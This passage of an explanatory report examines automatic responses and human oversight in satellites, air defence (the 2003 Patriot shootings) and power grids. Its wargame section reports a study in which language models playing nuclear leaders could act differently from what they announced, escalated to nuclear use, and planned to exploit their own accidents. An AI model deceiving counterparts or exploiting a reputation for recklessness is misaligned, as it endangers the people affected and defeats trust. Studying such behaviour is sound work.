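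This supports the claim that one country can see a threat in another's manoeuvre, but it doesn't show that AI caused the dispute. Starlink satellites can avoid collisions automatically, but neither government's account established that either satellite was responding to an alarm. A descent lasting several weeks was not a split-second decision. The dispute ended in diplomatic letters and press statements, without retaliation. An agreed contact who answered messages, or a published flight plan that the Chinese controllers trusted, might have prevented most of it.

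### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

China's complaint relied partly on Article V of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which requires countries to report dangers to astronauts. Article IX, which covers interference, requires countries to conduct their activities in space with "due regard" to the corresponding interests of the others. If a country has reason to believe that an activity it or its companies are planning could harmfully interfere with another's peaceful activities, it must consult internationally before going ahead. A country that fears such interference may request consultations.

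These duties fall on governments. Article VI also makes them responsible for their companies' activities in space, so the United States can't dismiss a complaint about Starlink as a private matter. But the treaty doesn't define harmful interference, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether forcing a space station to move qualifies. The treaty also requires governments only to consult, not to reach an agreement.

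Automatic manoeuvres also make it unclear what counts as the planned activity. If each manoeuvre is a separate activity, there may be no time to consult, as Ormsbee argues. If the activity is the whole system of automatic avoidance, the government has months or years to consult others about the system's rules. Due regard might then mean telling other operators when the satellites will move and how far. The treaty doesn't specify which interpretation is right.

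Ormsbee proposes that the automatic systems consult each other directly. He would also expand the definition of harmful interference to cover chains of damage, and hold operators to the standard of a "reasonable person". Direct messages between satellites would help prevent collisions, since two computers can exchange planned paths in seconds. These messages would do less to reassure a country that suspected an attack, because a hostile operator could send a false plan.

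Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025) point out in *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, that no binding rules deal explicitly with AI in space. The general duties still apply whether a person or a computer steers the satellite. The greater difficulty is proving who was at fault. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a country whose satellite damages another in orbit has to pay only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. The victim might have to show what was wrong with the software's choice, using records that only the other operator has.

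### What happened in the wargames

Researchers can use wargames to explore how countries might react to one another's machines. None of the three games below tested an anomaly detector or an automatic response in orbit, so they are indirect evidence at best.

The US research institute RAND ran a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the scenario, which the report's lead author, Yuna Wong, described in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines to show that they were serious, so switching off human control became a way to send a threat. The researchers expected machines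 to be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

RAND described the report as exploratory and limited it to conventional conflict. There was no comparison game in which people made every decision, and people can also escalate by accident, so the report can show that fast machines could cause escalation but not that they make it more likely.

The CSIS study came closer to an experiment. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years of national-security experience played the leaders of a fictional country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups and gave only one of them information about the rival's AI capabilities. Everything else was the same for both groups. The players didn't know that the organisers had planned the rival's moves in advance to make the crisis worse in each of three rounds.

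In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, military, economic and informational options. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of response, and nobody relied on military force alone. CSIS sees this as evidence against the view that AI inevitably makes crises more dangerous.

The result is reassuring about how experienced people act when they know a rival has AI, but it is not strong evidence that AI has no effect. With roughly 15 people in each group, the study would probably have detected only a large difference. It also tested the effect of knowing about a rival's AI, while people still made the decisions. Some players worried that the rival's automated warning system might misread the extra surveillance they wanted to order, but the game didn't simulate that kind of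 mistake.

CSIS responds to that worry by arguing that wars are rare, so software trained on past events would probably treat extra surveillance as routine rather than as a sign of war. This is a good argument about software that estimates how likely different explanations are, but it doesn't apply to an anomaly detector, which doesn't compare explanations.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London replaced the human players with language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

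Payne also included accidents. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model what had happened. The opponent saw the action and had to guess whether it was deliberate. This is the closest that any of the three wargames came to a country misreading an automatic response. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and the models sometimes tried to take advantage of their own accidents. After one, Gemini planned to use the reputation for recklessness it thought the mistake had given it.

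At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident. In one of the accidents, GPT-5.2 ordered strikes that it described as limited to military targets, and the simulation turned them into a full nuclear attack. When one side took any nuclear action, from a threat upwards, the other reduced its aggression only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

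GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. If time pressure explains even part of it, a test without a deadline could make a model look safer than it is.

The high rate of nuclear use in the games is weak evidence of how often real governments would use such weapons. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The games had winners and losers, and the instructions gave one country a leader who liked taking risks. No people played the same games, so the results can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. Only three games had no accident, too few to measure how much the accidents contributed to escalation.

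### Could automation make a crisis less likely?

Many automatic responses threaten nobody. A satellite does no damage by moving away from an approaching object, and other countries may never notice if it blocks a suspicious command. Bailey and Tinney argue that spacecraft must be able to block malicious commands or switch to a safe configuration without waiting for instructions from the ground, because skilled attackers will strike when telemetry isn't readily available. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega write that a weapon may reach a satellite in low orbit within minutes.

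These responses don't depend on attribution either. A satellite can close a compromised radio channel without knowing whether an enemy, a criminal or a software fault is responsible. Software can still block legitimate commands by mistake, and Bailey and Tinney want each mission to decide how much of that risk it can accept before allowing automatic blocking. But a mistaken block mostly harms the satellite's own operator, and nobody else has a reason to retaliate.

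Evasion is harder to keep private. Moving away from one satellite may mean moving towards another, and other countries can see the new orbit but not the reason for it. An operator could reduce suspicion by publishing a rule, for example that its satellites always raise their orbits slightly if an unknown object is due to pass within 10 kilometres. Other countries would then have less reason to look for a political decision behind a move. Predictable automation of this kind might cause less alarm than a person who sometimes moved the satellite and sometimes didn't.

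The rule would have to be simple enough for others to check. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega warn that AI systems that continue to learn may behave unexpectedly and cause unintended escalation, so publishing a general description of such a system would not help much. But a predictable satellite is easier to manipulate. A rival could approach it repeatedly to make it waste fuel, or drive a warning satellite away from the area it is meant to watch.

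People do not always calm a crisis. In June 1980, a person ordered American bomber crews to their aircraft before checking the warning, and the people in RAND's game chose to give their machines more freedom in order to look tough. A well-tested rule that allowed only a small evasive manoeuvre could be safer than a frightened officer with a wider choice of responses, but it could also act on a false alarm that the officer would have recognised.

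Human decisions have the advantage of being slow, which gives others time to discover a mistake, but a machine can provide a delay too. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Prices in an important futures market stopped falling after the exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. The exchange could impose that pause on every trader, but no authority can impose one on the satellites of two rival countries, so the countries would have to agree on it before a crisis.

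## Does a person in the loop catch the machine's errors?

A pause before acting gives people time to find a mistake, but they may still miss it. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alarms, of which 10 are true, and an engineer reviews them all. The engineer passes 90% of the true alarms and rejects 95% of the false ones. Nine true alarms and about 50 false ones survive, so precision rises from 1% to

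9 ÷ (9 + 49.5) ≈ 0.15, or about 15%

Review helps because the engineer accepts 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones, an 18-fold difference. But about 85% of the alarms the engineer accepts are still false, and one of the ten real faults has been dismissed. A second engineer with the same skill would leave about eight true alarms and two or three false ones, a precision of 77%. As with combined detectors, this only works if the two engineers make different mistakes.

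The result also depends heavily on how many false alarms the engineer rejects. If that share fell from 95% to 80%, the engineer would accept 198 false alarms and precision would be only 4%. An engineer might reject fewer because they trust the software too much or their attention fades. After hundreds of false alarms, they might also stop taking alarms seriously and dismiss real faults.

### Accepting a machine's wrong answer

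Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence, or to miss what it fails to report. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most of these ten rounds, after participants gave a first answer, an AI or a human analyst suggested one that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could then change theirs.

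Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the likelihood of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

The experiment is better evidence about reliance than about error, because these figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

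In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The study looked separately at cases in which the AI was wrong. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the cadets had an 8.3% chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer, compared with 18.2% for the public.

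If engineers accepted false alarms as often as the cadets did, the precision in the example above would be about 10%, and at the public's rate it would be about 5%. The experiment probably understates how often wrong advice changed a right answer. The number of trials suggests that the researchers included rounds in which participants had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI, so they had no right answer to change. The finding that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time has the same problem, because it seems to include people who were right from the start.

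Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results. That is plausible, but the cadets also did better in practice, getting 77% of answers right compared with the public's 52%, and they took part three years later. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they couldn't separate the effect of training from differences in who goes to West Point. The cadets responded sensibly to information about the adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told it was thoroughly tested as when told it was still in testing. This information made little difference to the public.

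Better software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. When a detector is nearly always right, its reviewers have little reason to check it and get little practice at finding mistakes.

### Fading attention and lost trust

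Long periods without an incident make it hard to stay alert. In 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which servicemen watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps for two hours. They had to report each time it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second, and did no better after that.

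Mackworth's task resembles the job of a person on the loop, who has to watch a machine and notice when it makes a mistake. It is less like reviewing alarms, because each alarm alerts the reviewer. But an engineer who has rejected 200 alarms in a row may look less carefully at the next one.

Frequent false alarms can also teach people to ignore warnings. In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues gave students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so when a quarter were true, they answered about a quarter. If engineers did the same with 1,000 alarms of which 10 were true, they would check about 10 alarms and probably miss all 10 faults. But that 1% rate is far below those the experiment tested, and a professional responsible for a satellite has more to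 lose than a student in a laboratory.

Experienced staff don't always react this way. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied collision warnings at American air traffic control centres. Nearly half the warnings were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore warnings. They had their own radar picture, so they could see why the software had raised the alarm and quickly judge whether it mattered.

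People can also wrongly override a machine. In 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification. The Navy's investigation found, more narrowly, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship.

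### Do people and AI do better together?

Many experiments show that people do better with an AI's help than alone, but that doesn't show whether the person improves on the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that tested people, AI and the two together. It measured differences in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring systems could be compared. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. For decisions with a fixed set of options, such as whether to accept an alarm, the shortfall was 0.27.

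The results depended on who was better at the task. If the AI was better, adding a person made its performance worse by 0.54. If the person was better, the combination beat both of them by 0.46. One set of experiments illustrates the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

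Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. The participants who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews had no sound basis for disagreeing with the AI.

A larger analysis from October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone), found the same pattern. It used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each automated stage. The analysis also excludes simple classifiers, so it is less relevant to anomaly detectors than the 2024 analysis.

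In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an engineer does when reviewing an alarm. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each answered the whole question. An engineer who has time may be able to check a mission plan or call a colleague for information that the detector doesn't have. That would make alarm review more like the bird task, in which people improved on the AI.

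The analyses also measure average performance, while an operator may care more about avoiding a few disastrous actions. Human review that slightly lowered overall accuracy could still be worthwhile if it stopped the software from disconnecting a healthy battery. Dividing the work between people and AI might be better than having both answer the same question. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the researchers caution that the division of work may not be the cause.

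The aircraft experiments resemble missile defence more than satellite operations, because participants had only seconds to answer. Researchers studying satellite-tracking staff have mostly asked for their opinions. In *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024) interviewed a few US operators and developers about software that decides where telescopes should look. They treated people's willingness to hand over a task as part of trust, since some tasks require human approval however capable the software is. Such interviews can help designers build software that operators will accept, but they don't show how many of the software's errors operators would catch.

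### How Patriot shot down a British jet

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The main insider account is *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who has worked with the system since the late 1970s. Hawley explains that Patriot can't fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

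The logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more friendly aircraft to mistake for targets. According to Hawley, early studies advised against using automatic mode against aircraft, but the Army came to rely on that mode after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

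On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when the computer of a Patriot air-defence system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reports that the computer classified objects partly by their flight path. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just the narrower threat from Iraq, and were broad enough to include a descending Tornado.

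According to MIT Technology Review, the computer's conclusion appeared on the operators' screen as a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They could also query the aircraft by radio using identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado didn't reply, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without setting off a warning in the cockpit. A second, unencrypted form of IFF might have identified it, but the battery didn't have the codes.

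The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture. If the symbol was right, waiting could kill them. They fired and killed both men in the Tornado.

The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. It concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. The inquiry also blamed the classification criteria, the rules for firing, the battery's isolation, the IFF failures, and the planning of the jet's route.

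### The second shooting

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. Hawley says they put the launchers on standby, which let the computer stay in automatic mode but prevented it from firing until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

In early April, radar interference made the Patriot system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to make their launchers ready. According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare, not to approve a shot, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. In that mode, the order allowed Patriot to fire, and the first available launcher did. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, its radar found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the jet, killing the pilot.

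The problem went beyond these two cases. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot unit, said in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) that the unit's operators saw missiles that didn't exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the sky.

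The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths. It also engaged two friendly jets, so nine of its 11 engagements were against real threats. That precision of 82% would be excellent for a satellite's anomaly detector, but Patriot's two errors killed allied aircrew.

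Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions during the same month, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. With so many friendly flights, even a tiny error rate could be fatal. The board criticised the IFF system, poor information-sharing between air-defence units, and Patriot's largely automatic operation. It called for software, displays and training that would give operators more control.

### Who takes the blame?

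An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to be ready, because it judged there was enough evidence to stop the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. He argues that the crews in both cases did what the Army had trained them to do, and that the Army had encouraged them to trust the system too much.

A person who approves a machine's decision without the time or information to question it does little to prevent mistakes but is easy to blame for them afterwards. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The people who chose the classification criteria, shortened the training or left a battery without communications may then escape scrutiny. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air-defence systems, examines the Patriot shootings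 alongside three cases in which air defences shot down airliners.

Hawley says officials have often accepted little more than a "warm body" at the controls as human control. In his view, a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. His evidence is mostly his own experience, and he has an interest in being right because he had warned the Army about these problems in 1992. But the British inquiry independently found that a lack of time, training and information had limited what the crew that shot down the Tornado could do.

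The critique is less convincing as a claim about how investigators always behave. The RAF inquiry and the Defense Science Board both put much of the blame on equipment and organisation. US Navy investigators did the same after the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that they traced the error partly to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

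### When review works

Where oversight is only nominal, improving the reviewer's position could make it useful. A person needs enough time to understand the alarm as well as to press a button. Hawley says operators who have been watching a machine run itself are slower to notice a problem and take control. He quotes General Michael Vane, who asked after the shootings how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An engineer checking a satellite's warm battery might have hours to decide.

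That time is useful only if the person has new evidence to check, such as a command log or data from a separate sensor. The American officers had such data in June 1980, but the Patriot crew had little besides the missing IFF reply. That was weak evidence, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment doesn't reply either. If 1% of the 41,000 coalition flights had failed to reply, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights, compared with nine ballistic missiles.

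Reviewers also need real authority to refuse. A disruptive action is usually safest when it requires someone's approval, so that a confused or absent reviewer doesn't authorise it by default. Training and discipline matter too, because a crew that expects punishment for hesitating, but not for trusting the computer, has little freedom to refuse. After the second shooting, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission. That made another mistake less likely, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to request permission.

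The number of alarms has to fit the time available to review them. In an eight-hour shift, the engineer in the opening example would have less than 30 seconds for each of 1,000 alarms, but ten minutes for each of 48. An operator can reduce the load on each reviewer by merging related alarms, hiring more staff or raising the detector's threshold, though the detector would then miss more real faults.

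Finally, reviewers need practice on cases whose answers are known. If only 10 of 1,000 alarms were real faults, an engineer who dismissed them all would be right 99% of the time but miss every fault, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of skill. Supervisors can mix in recorded faults and false alarms, as airport security does when it adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. If an engineer caught 45 of 50 planted faults, the engineer's true detection rate would probably be between 78% and 97%. The test alarms must stay separate from anything that can trigger a real response, because a test scenario in the live system caused NORAD's false alarm in November 1979.

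The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. In 2017, Hawley considered this an improvement but not enough. Crews still moved to other jobs before they became expert, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

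## How do power, nuclear and water systems divide the work?

Power grids and nuclear plants use automatic devices for dangers that develop within seconds, and leave slower problems to their operators. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, but a short circuit on a power line can damage equipment in less than a second, which is too fast for a person to approve a response. Problems in water treatment usually develop more slowly, so staff often have hours to correct a mistake before the water reaches anyone's tap.

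### Protection that acts before a person can

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault. If a tree touches the line, for example, the current can jump to several times its normal level. A modern relay detects this in about a sixtieth of a second, and the breaker disconnects, or "trips", the line a few hundredths of a second later. A backup relay acts slightly later if the main relay or its breaker fails.

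Load shedding protects the grid as a whole by cutting off some customers. Generators have to produce as much power as customers use, and if a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops. If it drops too far, the generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Relays cut off customers before that happens. In continental Europe, where the normal frequency is 50 hertz, they start at 49 hertz and cut off more customers in steps if the frequency keeps falling. This is a consequential decision for people who had no say in it, but grid operators and regulators set the rules long beforehand.

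A nuclear reactor's protection system monitors readings such as pressure, temperature and the number of neutrons in the core. If they pass their limits, it releases control rods that drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. This "reactor trip" is the equivalent of a spacecraft's safe mode. Radioactive decay still heats the fuel, so cooling has to continue. In many European designs, automatic systems must be able to manage an accident for the first 30 minutes without the operators' help, which gives the operators time to work out what has happened.

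| Protection | Trigger | Typical time | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main relay and breaker | Short circuit on a high-voltage line | Less than 0.1 seconds | Disconnects the line |
| Backup relay | Apparent fault farther away | 1 to 2 seconds | Disconnects the line |
| Load shedding in Europe | Low frequency | 0.15 seconds or less | Disconnects some customers |
| Reactor trip | Several sensors past their limits | 2 to 4 seconds for the rods to drop | Stops the chain reaction |

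### Why two sensors out of four?

An unnecessary reactor shutdown can halt a plant's output for a day or more, while a missed fault could damage the core. Many plants reduce both risks by measuring the same quantity with four separate sensors and shutting down the reactor when any two readings indicate danger.

Suppose that over some period each sensor has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and that in a real emergency it has a 1% chance of failing to respond. A false trip requires at least two false alarms at once:

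P(false trip) = 1 − 0.99⁴ − (4 × 0.01 × 0.99³) ≈ 0.0006

The system misses a real emergency only if at least three sensors fail:

P(missed emergency) = (4 × 0.01³ × 0.99) + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

Other voting rules protect well against one kind of error at the expense of the other:

| Rule for shutting down | Chance of a false trip | Chance of missing an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
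| Any one of four | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 million |
| Any two of four | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Any three of four | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| All four | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |

Two out of four is better than three out of four because missing an emergency is worse than shutting down for no reason. It also lets technicians take one sensor out of service for testing. If the system then requires two of the remaining three to agree, the chance of either error is about 1 in 3,400, still much lower than with a single sensor.

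These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. If one in 20 of a sensor's failures had a cause that affected all four, such as a technician miscalibrating them all in the same way, the chance of missing an emergency would be at least 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. That is more than 100 times the chance in the table. Nuclear plants reduce this risk by giving sensors separate cables and power supplies, and by monitoring several physical quantities that would each reveal the same accident. Four copies of one machine-learning model would add much less protection, because they would all make the same mistakes.

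### Tested rules and learned detectors

A relay compares a few measurements with settings that an engineer chose, and it can only open a breaker. Engineers can calculate which currents and voltages will trip it, then feed those values into the relay to check. They can also test a reactor's protection system at each of its limits.

A learned detector is harder to test because it may base its output on dozens of readings at once. If it used 50 readings and each could only be high or low, there would be about a million billion combinations, and a computer that tried a million every second would need more than 35 years to test them all. Testers can check only a small sample, and the detector may behave differently in situations that neither the tests nor its training data covered. Retraining can also change its output.

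CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) makes a similar distinction. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. The guidance defines AI broadly enough to include the fixed routines in industrial controllers and some safety systems, but it concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents because using them safely is more complicated.

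Relays and reactor trips have worked well for decades, which is strong evidence that machines can act without approval when engineers have tested the rule and limited the response. Their record isn't evidence that a learned model could safely do the same job, because the model would make different mistakes. Even well-understood devices can do harm when many act at once, as they did in two large blackouts.

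### The 2003 blackout in North America

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, leaving about 50 million people without power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, describes nearly two hours in which operators could have acted but didn't realise they needed to, followed by about seven minutes in which automatic equipment acted too quickly for anyone to intervene.

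The trouble began at FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio. Its alarm software froze shortly after 2:14 p.m., and the control room got no warning. When the main server failed, the frozen program moved to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later, at 2:54. The computer staff received automatic messages about the server failures. They restarted the main server and saw all the expected programs running, but they didn't ask the operators whether the alarms worked. They learned that the alarms were still frozen when an operator told them at 3:42, almost an hour and a half after the last known alarm.

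In the meantime, FirstEnergy lost three major power lines because they touched trees that the company had failed to trim. None was overloaded, as they were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits. The relays correctly disconnected the lines, but each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

The operators had other clues. A neighbouring utility telephoned about a line that had briefly tripped at 2:27, but the operator dismissed the report because his own screen showed no problem. A nuclear plant and the regional grid coordinator also called. Some charts on the control-room wall had gone flat because the computers feeding them had stopped sending new readings, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy, which is a form of automation bias.

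The regional coordinator's alarms were working, but its staff missed them. Each alarm showed only which breaker had opened, so staff had to look up which line the breaker belonged to.

At 4:05:57, a relay disconnected another major line, Sammis–Star, although there was no fault on it. It was a zone 3 relay, a backup type that detects faults well beyond the end of its own line. It divides the voltage by the current to calculate the impedance, and trips when the result is low, which can indicate a short circuit. In a simplified example, a healthy line at 199,000 volts and 1,000 amps has an impedance of 199 ohms. If an emergency raised the current to 3,000 amps and cut the voltage by a fifth, the impedance would fall to 53 ohms. A relay set to trip below 60 ohms would disconnect the line, even though it was only overloaded.

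Another thirteen important lines tripped this way in less than five minutes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that all of these relays had operated according to their settings. They had measured low impedance correctly, but it didn't indicate a fault, as their designers had assumed it would. Like an anomaly detector reacting to a planned manoeuvre, they couldn't distinguish an unusual condition from a fault.

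The investigators concluded that the relays "greatly expanded and accelerated" the blackout but did not cause it. They thought the grid might have stayed stable for 15 minutes to an hour without those trips. Operators might have used that time to cut off some customers and save the rest of the grid. One overloaded line lasted 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal limit.

More automation could have helped too. FirstEnergy had no adequate automatic system for shedding load around Cleveland and Akron when the voltage fell. Modelling suggested that such a system might have acted early enough to reduce or eliminate the overloads that spread the blackout. The area did have automatic load shedding for low frequency, which cut off about 1,750 megawatts of demand within seconds, but by then it wasn't enough. The relays that spread the disturbance were also automatic, but they protected individual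 lines without regard to how losing those lines would affect the grid.

NERC, the industry body that set reliability standards for the North American grid, argues in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that people and organisations were to blame for decisions that left the grid vulnerable. It says neither a computer failure nor a tree should count as a cause. This view is fair to the operators, who were working with bad information, and also holds responsible those who chose the relay settings and neglected the trees.

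### The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, the electricity systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by the association of European grid operators, calls it the first event of its kind. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's media briefing, attributes the blackout to a combination of failures.

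The underlying problem was high voltage. Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Generators can absorb it to lower the voltage, but a generator that disconnects because the voltage is too high also stops absorbing reactive power. The voltage then rises further, and more generators disconnect.

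About half an hour before the collapse, the flow of power had begun to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected some lines, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage. At 12:32, the voltage began to climb quickly. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* lists the sequence that followed:

- At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped, which disconnected 355 megawatts of generation.
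- At 12:33:16, another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz.
- Over the next two seconds, wind and solar plants in several regions disconnected, removing another 928 megawatts.
- At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid.
- By 12:33:24, every connection between Spain and France had tripped.

Including smaller losses, more than 2,500 megawatts disappeared in about 78 seconds. Load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. It was mainly meant to correct low frequency, and here the voltage was too high. Cutting off customers may have raised the voltage further, because voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power.

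Some of the protection was too sensitive. The panel found generators that were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and others that disconnected immediately instead of waiting for a brief voltage rise to pass. The rules also left little margin, because Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts in some conditions but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age.

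It is unclear how many generators disconnected when they should have stayed on. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, the panel couldn't establish the cause of most of the trips during the main cascade. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected, and grid operators couldn't see or control most of them.

Spain's shunt reactors also responded too slowly because operators connected and disconnected them by hand. These large coils, which are unrelated to nuclear reactors, absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage. The operators had switched some off a few minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. By 12:32 about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was in use, and the operators couldn't connect the rest in time. The panel recommended controlling the coils automatically and checking the generators' protection settings.

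Both blackouts support automatic protection, but only with settings that take the rest of the grid into account. Neither investigation identified a cause that involved a learned model, so the blackouts don't show whether such a model would have recognised the danger sooner or disconnected even more equipment by mistake. FirstEnergy could have discovered its frozen alarms without AI, using a simple program that sent a test alarm every minute and alerted the operators when it failed to arrive.

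### A learned detector in a water plant

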